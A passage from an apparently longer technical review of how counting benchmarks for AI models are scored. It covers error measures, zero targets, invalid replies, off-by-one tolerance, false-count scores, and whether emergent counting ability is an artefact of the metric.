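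The same caution applies to objects that appear many times. The average entity NAE changes little as the most repeated object goes from one appearance to three, then rises sharply at four or more. In the printed groups with the most repetition, the target for the entity questions is 1, so every mistake receives the maximum error. But not all models follow the average. GPT-6 Astra's entity NAE rises from 33% with one appearance to 50% with four or more, while Muse-Glimmer-30B's falls from 35% to 26%. Both models had the same targets, so the opposite trends must come from their answers.

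### How small counts can reduce a group's score to zero

The main ranking uses a single Score. For each group, the researchers subtract the average bounded NAE for each kind of question from 1 and multiply the results:

group score = 100 × (1 − appearance NAE) × (1 − entity NAE) × (1 − formation NAE) × (1 − correspondence NAE)

If a group lacks one of the four kinds of question, its product leaves out that factor. The Score is the average of these products over all groups. Because the factors are multiplied, a model can't make up for a failure on one kind of question with good answers on the others.

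The die questions show how much one mistake can matter. In each row, the model gets only one question in the group wrong.

| Mistake | Group score |
|---|---|
| Answers 5 instead of 6 for the most reflections of one die | 94 |
| Answers 6 instead of 7 for all appearances | 86 |
| Answers 5 instead of 6 for the reflections | 83 |
| Answers 2 instead of 1 for the dice with more than one reflection | 67 |
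| Answers 2 instead of 1 on one of the two entity questions | 50 |
| Answers 2 instead of 1 on both entity questions | 0 |

How much an error lowers the score depends on the size of the target and the number of questions of the same kind. A wrong answer of 2 lowers the group score by a third when it is one of three correspondence questions, and by half when it is one of two entity questions. If a group has only one question and its answer is 0 or 1, a miss by one reduces the group score to zero. By contrast, a model that found only four of the seven appearances would keep 57 points.

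The two entity questions about the die are nearly the same question in different words, so a model that misunderstands the scene will probably get both wrong. It then scores 0 for the group even if its other five answers are perfect.

The results for people show how severe this is. Their Score is 97.10, and they answered 95.98% of groups perfectly. The perfect groups contribute 95.98 points, leaving 1.12 points for the other 4.02% of groups. Groups with a mistake therefore kept only 28% of their points on average, even though people's average error is a few hundredths of an object per question.

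Qwen3.8-27B has a Score of 28.84 with separate questions. The simple average of its results for the four kinds of question is about 68, and the product of the four overall averages is about 21. The Score is higher than the product partly because the model's failures tend to fall in the same groups, and a group already at zero can't lose more points.

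## Right answers of zero and answers that cannot be read

NAE is undefined when the right answer is 0 or when a model's reply contains no number. Two tests from late 2026 had to deal with these cases. CountDrawBench, which asks models to count symbols in technical drawings, includes questions whose right answer is 0. RepProbe, which asks them to count repeated actions in video, has no right answer below 1 but needs a rule for replies without a number.

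### Counting symbols in technical drawings

*Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings* (Li, Yang and Xu, 2026) presents CountDrawBench, a test built from 707 floor plans, circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings and pictures of molecules. A typical question asks for the number of bedroom doors on a plan or nitrogen atoms in a molecule. Of the 1,574 questions, 108 have the answer 0, 944 have answers from 1 to 5, and 522 have answers above 5, up to 76. Li and colleagues kept questions about atoms and structures that a molecule does not contain, to test whether models notice the absence.

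The researchers report exact-match accuracy and MAE. The table shows three of the models. CountDraw-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that they trained on 7,000 similar questions.

| Right answer | Questions | Gemini 3.8 Flash, exact | Gemini, MAE | Qwen3.5-9B, exact | Qwen, MAE | CountDraw-9B, exact | CountDraw, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 91.7% | 2.23 | 88.0% | 3.31 | 88.9% | 1.77 |
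| 1 to 5 | 944 | 57.8% | 1.86 | 48.5% | 2.75 | 51.8% | 2.65 |
| 6 to 10 | 336 | 51.8% | 4.62 | 37.5% | 3.80 | 49.4% | 2.19 |
| 11 or more | 186 | 61.8% | 5.70 | 52.2% | 5.81 | 55.9% | 5.25 |
| All | 1,574 | 59.3% | 2.93 | 49.3% | 3.37 | 54.3% | 2.80 |

All three models are most accurate when the right answer is 0, but their mistakes there are large. Gemini got nine of these 108 questions wrong, and its errors add up to about 241, an average of about 27 per wrong answer. The average is also about 27 for Qwen, and about 16 for CountDraw.

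A program that always answers 0 would be right on 6.9% of the questions and have an MAE of 4.66, which is the average correct answer. Three of the open models Li and colleagues tested, including InternVL3.5-8B, were right about 24% of the time but had MAEs between 9.95 and 14.85.

### What CountDrawBench does with an invalid reply

Li and colleagues count a reply without a valid whole number as incorrect, and write that they "use zero for their count-error calculation". This could mean either that they treat the reply as an answer of 0, so that the error equals the target, or that they set the error itself to 0. The paper does not specify which, but treating the reply as an answer of 0 makes more sense, because if the error were 0, a model that never gave a number would have a perfect MAE.

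Both interpretations have the same effect on zero-count questions. An invalid reply counts as wrong but adds nothing to the MAE, so a model can lower its MAE by giving no number instead of a wrong one. If all nine of Gemini's wrong replies to these questions had been invalid, its accuracy would be unchanged, but its overall MAE would fall from 2.93 to 2.78, moving it from behind CountDraw to ahead of it on that measure.

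The reward that Li and colleagues used to train CountDraw can also be higher for an invalid reply than for a wrong number. In the part that checks the count, an exact answer scores 1, an invalid reply scores 0, and a wrong number scores 0.5 × (1 − bounded NAE), so answering 9 for 10 scores 0.45. Another part compares the answer with the sum of the model's separate counts for the four quarters of the image. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the difference and adds a small bonus if the sum is correct. This part does not apply to invalid replies. If the right answer is 0, the quarters add up to 0 and the model answers 5, the two parts total −0.6, compared with 0 for an invalid reply.

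### Counting repeated actions in video

For *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut 32,233 clips from exercise videos, each containing 1 to 20 complete repetitions of an exercise such as push-ups. They also generated 10,000 artificial clips in which one thing changes repeatedly, such as a disc that flashes on and off. They tested seven general video language models on both sets, and two specialist repetition counters, ESCounts and RepNet, on the exercise clips.

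A reply without a readable number is scored as an answer of 0, so that a model cannot gain by failing to answer. The NAE of such a reply is always 1, which is less than the NAE of any answer more than twice the target, so a model can still gain in some cases. For example, if a clip shows one push-up and a model would have answered 5, giving no number lowers its NAE from 4 to 1.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal also treat every answer above 40 as 40, so the largest possible NAE is 39 at a target of 1, 3 at a target of 10 and 1 at a target of 20. An unreadable reply therefore scores the same as the worst overcount at a target of 20, but much better than many overcounts at a target of 1.

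These are the results on the exercise clips. The last three columns give off-by-one accuracy, the share of answers that differ from the target by at most 1.

| System | MAE | Mean NAE | Exact match | Off-by-one, 1 to 6 | Off-by-one, 7 to 13 | Off-by-one, 14 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCounts | 1.07 | 0.19 | 41.9% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 65.6% |
| RepNet | 2.20 | 0.32 | 21.7% | 79.1% | 36.4% | 21.3% |
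| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 2.89 | 0.43 | 17.5% | 62.1% | 43.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.02 | 0.68 | 12.9% | 62.9% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Video-R1-7B | 6.24 | 1.35 | 7.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 4.2% |
| VideoChat-R1.5-7B | 6.41 | 1.40 | 7.0% | 25.7% | 21.0% | 3.2% |
| LongVILA-R1-7B | 7.70 | 1.47 | 6.5% | 33.1% | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.98 | 1.51 | 7.3% | 21.0% | 23.0% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 6.80 | 2.19 | 4.8% | 2.1% | 33.0% | 5.3% |

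Five of the seven general models have a mean NAE above 1, so a model that never gave a readable answer would rank ahead of them. InternVL3.5 has a lower MAE than Video-R1 but a higher mean NAE. Cosmos-Reason2 leads the general models partly because it received more frames per clip, typically 57 compared with 16 for the others.

Unreadable replies had little influence on these scores. On a subset of 10,000 exercise clips, they made up 1.5% of LongVILA's replies and less than 0.7% of every other general model's. This is partly because the program that extracts answers accepts almost any number. If a reply has no marked answer and no line with only a number on it, the program takes the last number in the text, so it would read "5 push-ups in 12 seconds" as 12. Taken literally, its rule would also read "8-10" as minus 10, which then becomes 0 because Khoshnoodi and Bargal raise negative answers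 to 0.

### Off-by-one accuracy

Researchers who count repetitions often use off-by-one accuracy because people can disagree about whether a half-finished movement at the start or end of a video counts. The measure accepts any answer for which

|ŷ − y| ≤ 1

This measure accepts any answer within one of the target, which is a tolerance of 5% at a target of 20 and 100% at a target of 1. If a clip contains one repetition, a model that misses it and answers 0 is therefore marked correct. So is a model that gives no readable answer, because RepProbe records that reply as 0.

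A relative tolerance, by contrast, is strictest at small targets.

Off-by-one accuracy is so lenient at small targets that a constant answer can do well there. The artificial clips in RepProbe are divided equally among the targets from 1 to 20. A program that always answers 3 would have an off-by-one accuracy of 50% on targets from 1 to 6, and four of the seven models scored lower. Over all targets, the program would have an off-by-one accuracy of 15% and a mean NAE of 0.71. The models' off-by-one accuracies were between 13.5% and 17.5% and their mean NAEs between 0.69 and 0.87, so by these measures none of them did much better than the program.

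Khoshnoodi and Bargal describe a collapse in counting at high targets. Part of that collapse comes from the fixed tolerance. They scored Qwen3-VL again on the 10,000-clip subset, which has equal numbers of each target:

| Targets | Off-by-one accuracy | MAE | MAE divided by the average target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 58.9% | 2.45 | 0.70 |
| 7 to 13 | 14.0% | 6.97 | 0.70 |
| 14 to 20 | 4.7% | 13.43 | 0.79 |

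Relative to the target, Qwen3-VL's errors are nearly as large on short clips as on long ones. Its off-by-one accuracy still falls steeply as the target rises, because an error of 70% is often within one repetition at a target of 2 and never at a target of 15. The tolerance does not explain the gap between the general models and ESCounts, since ESCounts was scored with the same tolerance and still reached 65.6% on the highest targets.

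The choice of measure reverses one result. Khoshnoodi and Bargal gave Qwen3-VL eight frames for every repetition, so that long clips were not at a disadvantage. Its MAE rose from 2.93 at a target of 5 to 7.86 at a target of 20, and they take this as evidence that high counts are harder. But the error as a fraction of the target fell from 0.59 to 0.39.

They also tested whether the count could be read from the internal states of two of the models. For this they used a simple classifier trained on 1,000 labelled clips. For Cosmos-Reason2 on the artificial clips, the classifier had an off-by-one accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 16.1% for the model's own answers. They conclude that the models represent the count but fail to report it, and instead tend to give the same few numbers. The result on the artificial clips is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because sixteen frames cannot show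 20 separate flashes. At high counts, the classifier may have learned to recognise the pattern that each number of flashes leaves in the sampled frames.

### Papers in which "MAE" is already a normalised error

RepProbe reports MAE and normalised MAE under separate names. Many earlier papers on repetition counting use "MAE" for an error already divided by the true count. *Counting Out Time* (2020), which introduced RepNet, defines it this way, and so do *TransRAC* (2022), *Skim then Focus* (2024) and *Continuous Perception Matters* (2024).

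The nMAE in *DiffRAC* (Xiao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is comparable to the mean NAE in RepProbe, not to its MAE. *DiffRAC* lists an nMAE of 0.213 for ESCounts on videos from RepCount, the collection that also supplied RepProbe's exercise clips. In RepProbe, ESCounts has a mean NAE of 0.19 and an MAE of 1.07. A reader who compared 0.213 with 1.07 could wrongly conclude that ESCounts did five times worse in RepProbe.

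Normalised scores do not all use the same formula. Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Short Note on Evaluating RepNet for Temporal Repetition Counting in Videos* that the code for TransRAC and ESCounts adds 0.1 to the true count before dividing, to avoid division by zero when a video has no repetitions. RepNet's original score does not include this constant. On the Countix dataset, RepNet scored 0.308 without the constant and 0.300 with it.

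Adding the constant of 0.1 to a true count of several repetitions makes little difference to the score. When the true count is 0, however, the constant is the whole denominator, so an answer of 5 would have a normalised error of 50.

Dwibedi and colleagues also found a misleading baseline. *TransRAC* reported a normalised error of 0.9985 and an off-by-one accuracy of 0.9% for a modified RepNet on the UCFRep dataset, and later papers repeated these figures as if they belonged to the original RepNet, which scored 0.209 and 73.3%. A program that always answers 0 would get roughly the same scores as the modified version, so a normalised error near 1 with almost no correct answers is a reason to check whether a system was working at all.

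The survey by Owusu and Sheshappanavar gives a general version of the formula with an added constant:

normalised count error = |ŷ − y| / (y + ε)

It does not give a value for ε (epsilon), although results can depend heavily on that choice.

### One set of answers under eight rules

Suppose a test has four questions with targets 0, 1, 2 and 50, and a model answers 1, 1, 3 and 45. Its absolute errors are 1, 0, 1 and 5. For each of eight scoring rules, the table shows the model's score, the share of that score that comes from the question with target 0, and the score if the model had answered 10 to that question instead of 1.

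| Rule | Score | Share from the zero target | Score if the false count is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NAE, zero targets dropped | 0.20 | 0% | 0.20 |
| Denominator at least 1 | 0.40 | 63% | 2.65 |
| Denominator at least 1, result capped at 1 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.40 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 0.36 | 70% | 2.61 |
| 0.1 added to the denominator | 2.64 | 95% | 25.1 |
| 0.01 added to the denominator | 25.1 | 99% | 250 |
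| Pooled NAE | 0.13 | 14% | 0.30 |
| MAE | 1.75 objects | 14% | 4.00 objects |

NWPU-Crowd leaves empty scenes out of the measure, so a model that reports objects in an empty scene is not penalised, however many it reports. *PhysCount* caps the error instead, which penalises any false count but gives answers of 1 and 10 the same score when the right answer is zero.

If a constant is added to the denominator, each object that a model reports when the target is zero adds 1 divided by the constant to the error. With a constant of 0.01, each object adds 100, so the mean is almost useless for judging performance on the other questions. With a constant of 1, each object adds only 1, but mistakes on small counts look milder. For example, answering 3 when the target is 2 scores 0.33 instead of 0.5.

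### A separate score for absent objects

False counts can be scored separately rather than averaged with other errors. *Mind the Prompt* (Ciampi, Messina and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called PrACo that does this for programs that count whatever object a user names. Each picture contains one kind of object, but the program also has to count every other kind in the dataset, and the right answer to each of those extra questions is 0.

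For each picture, Ciampi and colleagues average the false counts and divide by the number of objects present, then average the results over all the pictures. If a picture shows 20 marbles and a program reports 15 elephants and 5 eggs, the average false count is 10 and the picture scores 0.5. A perfect program scores 0, and a score of 1 means that the program typically reports as many absent objects as there are real ones.

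Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues (2026), in *Does it Really Count?*, extended the benchmark and tested ten programs. Six of them show how little the usual MAE reveals about false counts:

| Program | MAE for the object present | False-count score |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE | 15.23 | 0.08 |
| UPC | 15.82 | 1.21 |
| CounTX | 15.92 | 0.95 |
| CountGD | 15.95 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Count | 17.59 | 1.27 |
| TFPOC | 24.79 | 0.75 |

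The first four programs have nearly the same MAE, but UPC's false-count score is about 15 times DAVE's. UPC and CLIP-Count seem to count whatever is in the picture, largely regardless of which object they are asked to count. In 62% of the pictures, CLIP-Count's average answer for absent objects was at least as close to the true number of the object present as its answer for that object was.

DAVE got its low score after Ciampi and colleagues changed it to also receive the name of the object in the picture, which a user may not be able to supply. The original program, which assumes that the named object is present, scored 1.05. The change barely affected its MAE, which was 15.16 before and 15.23 after.

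Ciampi and colleagues divide the false count by the number of real objects because they expect false counts to grow with the number of things in a picture. They consider 10 false dogs negligible in a picture of 1,000 people, where the score would be 0.01. With 5 people, the same 10 dogs would score 2. Dividing this way is reasonable for judging how readily a program mistakes people for dogs, but someone who needs to know whether there are any dogs would be equally misled in both cases.

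The newer version of the benchmark divides by all the objects present, because it adds 200 photographs that each show between two and seven kinds of object. On these, CountGD has a better false-count score than a program called GroundingREC (0.09 compared with 0.18), but its MAE is nearly twice as high (18.4 compared with 9.6). With two separate scores, users can decide which kind of mistake matters more to them. But the false-count score still divides by zero when a photograph contains no objects, so such photographs need a plain average of the false counts.

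## Whether counting ability appears suddenly as models grow

The choice of score affects both which of two models looks better and how performance appears to change with model size. Hou and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama in the Padova study and concluded that counting improves gradually with size. For other abilities, researchers have reported sudden jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

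### How an all-or-nothing score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the score and not from the models. They start from the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they write

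loss = (N / c)^α

chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)

where c and α are constants and α is negative. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and only a perfect answer earns credit. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ (chance that one token is right)^L

wrong tokens per answer ≈ L × (1 − chance that one token is right)

The table applies these formulas to answers of five tokens. Each row is a larger model with half the loss of the one above.

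| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 4.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 78% | 1.1 | 29% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 0.6 | 54% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about one at each of the first three steps. Exact-match accuracy is almost zero for the first two models and then climbs steeply.

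Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. When the right answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. Performance improved smoothly with model size on that measure.

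Small tests also contributed to the apparent jumps. A model that is right once in 1,000 questions will usually score zero on a test of 100. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on it appeared under one of two scores, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

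Finally, they created a jump on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild images improved smoothly when scored by average squared error. But when the score was the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A percentage tolerance in a counting test is the same kind of cut-off, as is the 80% accuracy rule in Yehudai and colleagues' 2024 version.

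Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of emergent abilities in language models may be products of the analysis. They do not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

Token edit distance suits some counting tasks better than others. If a model has to write a one-token word 40 times and writes it 43 times, the answer is three deletions away from the right one. The edit distance equals the absolute error, and dividing it by 40 gives the NAE. In a naming task, edit distance can mislead, and absolute error and NAE are better measures of a near miss. If each digit is a token, 199 is three replacements away from 200, while 900 is only one.

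### A counter with proportional noise

The same effect can arise in counting even when the answer is a single token. Suppose a model's answer is the true count plus random noise in proportion to the count, as in Weber's law, rounded to a whole number:

ŷ = round(y + s × y × Z)

Here s is the size of the noise as a share of the count, and Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The answer is exact when the noise amounts to less than half an object in either direction:

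exact-match accuracy = probability that |Z| < 1 / (2 × s × y)

Now suppose that each step up in model size halves the noise.

| Noise (s) | Accuracy at 50 | Mean NAE at 50 | Accuracy at 2 | Mean NAE at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 0.32 | 47% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.16 | 79% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 8% | 0.080 | 99% | 0.006 |
| 5% | 16% | 0.040 | 100% | about 0 |
| 2.5% | 31% | 0.019 | 100% | about 0 |
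| 1.25% | 58% | 0.009 | 100% | about 0 |
| 0.625% | 89% | 0.002 | 100% | about 0 |

At a target of 50, accuracy changes little over the first few models, then rises from 16% to 89% in three steps. Mean NAE, by contrast, falls steadily throughout, roughly halving at every step except the last.

The accuracy formula depends only on s × y, so larger targets need proportionally less noise to reach the same accuracy. Half the answers are exact when the noise is about 37% for a target of 2, 7.4% for 10 and 1.5% for 50. For any target, the noise must halve about 3.7 times for accuracy to rise from 10% to 90%. Whether that rise looks sudden depends on how much the noise falls from one model to the next. If each model had a sixteenth of the noise of the one before, accuracy for a target of 50 could go from 2% to 31% to almost 100% across three models.

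While accuracy is still low, it doubles each time the noise halves, so a large enough test would show this early progress too. But on a test of 50 questions, a model with an accuracy of 2% has more than a one-in-three chance of getting every question wrong. It takes roughly 600 questions per model to tell 2% from 4% with reasonable confidence. Fifty questions are easily enough to tell a mean NAE of 0.32 from one of 0.16, because the standard error is only about 11% of the mean.

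### Why NAE can't smooth small targets

At a target of 2, mean NAE does not halve at each step. It falls almost threefold, then 17-fold, and is then practically zero. The reason is that nearly every miss at such a small target is by one. Each such miss has an NAE of 1/y, so if there are no larger ones,

mean NAE at target y = (1 − accuracy) / y

On a chart of results by model size, the NAE curve is then the accuracy curve turned upside down and rescaled, so any jump in accuracy appears as a drop in NAE at the same model size. If accuracy at a target of 2 rises from 20% to 90% between two model sizes, mean NAE falls from 0.40 to 0.05.

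The same happens at larger targets once a model never misses by more than one. In the last row of the table, mean NAE at a target of 50 is (1 − 0.89) / 50, or about 0.002.

A finer measure has to use the probabilities the model gives to different numbers. Suppose there are two objects to count, and models always give their most likely answer. A model that assigns 45% to "2" and 55% to "3" answers 3 every time. A slightly larger model that assigns 55% to "2" and 45% to "3" answers 2 every time. Accuracy rises from 0% to 100% and NAE falls from 0.5 to 0, although the probability of the right answer rises by only 10 percentage points.

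### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Several studies have found jumps that remain when researchers use probabilities or loss, which suggests that not all reported jumps are products of scoring.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option, and found the same threshold.

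Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It is the sum of the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model knows any answers, so Du and colleagues argue that an improvement from 1.5 towards 0.75 is not an improvement in the ability being tested.

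Du and colleagues raise the same objection to one of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, in which jumps in the accuracy of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. By Du and colleagues' reckoning, only the largest model did better than guessing.

Chance during training can also produce jumps. A number called the seed sets a model's random starting point, and most studies of scale train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from 250 seeds per size on a task related to counting. Given 5 and 9, for example, a model had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60.

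At intermediate sizes, some models mostly succeeded on the longer sequences and the rest mostly failed. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose abruptly with model size for one seed and in a nearly straight line for another. The share of seeds that succeeded changed more gradually, but it did not always rise. As the researchers widened four-layer models, average accuracy fell and then rose, even though the successful models kept improving.

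Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact matching had created the two groups by using the loss on the worst token in each sequence. The groups were still visible, though the failing group was more spread out. When they retrained a small Qwen model from 80 random starting points on exam questions, they also found two groups in the ordinary loss. This is good evidence that some jumps are real for an individual model. But writing numbers in order is closer to numbering items aloud than to working out how many there are.

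In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps inside the network. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to predict the next number. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Larger models reached this point earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

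The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the copy from just before it, they recovered most of the gain. The network itself had therefore changed quickly, although a jump during training differs from a jump between model sizes. Because each seed jumps at a different time, an average over many seeds could still rise gradually.

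According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

### A rising limit can look sudden or gradual

Under the noise model, misses shrink before they disappear. But many language models count exactly up to some length and then fail badly. Suppose that they are off by half the target beyond that limit, and that larger models have higher limits. At a target of 50, accuracy then stays at 0% and NAE at 0.5 until the limit reaches 50, when accuracy jumps to 100% and NAE drops to 0.

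On a test with targets of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, the same models would appear to improve gradually. Each time the limit rose by ten, accuracy would go up by 10 percentage points and mean NAE would fall by 0.05. Averaging over targets can therefore hide jumps, and exact matching can make gradual improvement look sudden.

Dai and Fan cite Schaeffer and colleagues' argument to justify estimating each model's limit from its whole record of right and wrong answers. The first wrong answer would have been a poor estimate of the limit, because it was an isolated slip in 284 of 296 measurements. Their method avoids an arbitrary accuracy threshold, but it still scores each answer as right or wrong.

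The sharp drop they found as lists get longer also does not imply a sharp rise as models get larger. Each model could begin to fail within a narrow range of lengths, even if that range rises slowly with model size. Dai and Fan report that counting capacity is correlated with scale but that scale does not fully explain it. In *Give the Model a Finger*, the Qwen models, which included versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters, all had limits of 6 or 7 dots.

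### The three sizes of Llama

In the Padova study, exact-match accuracy rose from about 10% for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to about 24% for the one with 70 billion, and the MAE fell from over 200 to about 70. The 8-billion-parameter model was in between. Hou and colleagues conclude that counting "gradually develops as model capacity increases" and is not emergent in the strict sense.

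Three model sizes are too few to show whether counting ability appears suddenly or gradually. The largest model has almost nine times as many parameters as the middle one, and a sudden change anywhere in that gap would look like a straight line on a chart with three points. A program that always answers with the same target would also be right 10% of the time. The results are therefore also consistent with a threshold, with the smallest model at the level of guessing and the largest above it.

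The three models come from different releases (Llama 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, from smallest to largest), although Hou and colleagues describe them as differing only in size. The two smaller models also received their own formatting instructions, which the researchers chose because they produced the most valid answers. Even so, only 75.8% of the smallest model's trials and 83.5% of the middle model's were valid, compared with 93.3% of the largest model's.

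Invalid trials count as wrong, so part of the rise in accuracy comes from models following the format more often. Among valid trials, accuracy still doubles, from about 13% to about 26%, which is some evidence of better counting.

The MAE is much weaker evidence. All three models have a worse MAE than a constant answer, which gets 25. Du and colleagues' objection to the Brier score applies here, since a model whose MAE improves but stays worse than guessing has not necessarily become better at counting.

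The whole fall in MAE could come from models learning when to stop, which would leave fewer runaway outputs. If 39% of a model's answers were at the cap of 512 and the rest were perfect, its MAE would be 200. With 14% at the cap, it would be about 70.

The drop in invalid trials, from 24.2% to 6.7% of the total, may also have contributed. If each invalid trial counted as an error of 512, this drop would lower the MAE by 90, about two thirds of the improvement.

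The noise model also fits these results badly. On the Padova targets, noise of about 11.5% would give an accuracy of 10% and an MAE of 5, while noise of 4.5% would give an accuracy of 24% and an MAE of 2. The MAEs of the smallest and largest Llama models are 35 to 40 times as high as these predictions, so most of their error must come from something other than slightly imprecise counts.

Averaging over different tasks could hide a jump here too. When the prompt told Llama 70B to count, it made only one error in its valid production trials. If the 24% is an average that gives equal weight to the four prompts and to naming and production, production with the counting prompt could account for up to 12.5 percentage points, about half of the total. Llama may become able to number each item as it writes only above a certain size. Separate results for each prompt and task would show whether this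 is so.

The Qwen3.5 models in *The Position Curse* allow a cleaner comparison, because they all come from one release. But the smallest was already right on 78% of lists, so these results can't show whether the ability first appeared suddenly or gradually in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Evidence that would decide the question

A convincing test would need many closely spaced model sizes, trained on the same data and given the same prompt, with several seeds for each size. Comparing models by training loss, as Du and colleagues did, would also help, because a smaller model trained for longer can match a larger one. Hou and colleagues note that smaller models sometimes counted better than larger ones.

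The researchers would have to score each target separately and report invalid answers and runaway outputs apart from ordinary miscounts. If counting improves gradually, the median error at a target such as 50 should shrink from perhaps 20 to 10 to 5 well before many answers are exact. If there is a threshold, the median error should stay close to the error from guessing, then fall sharply as accuracy rises. Results from several seeds would show whether a jump happens at the same model size every time or only becomes more likely as models grow.

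At targets of 1, 2 or 3, the size of the error follows accuracy so closely that it would not help, and researchers would need the probability that the model gives to the right number. Pythia offers much of what such a test requires, with several sizes, ten seeds for each of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues used, and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. But the largest of those five has only 410 million parameters, so most of the useful targets would probably be small.
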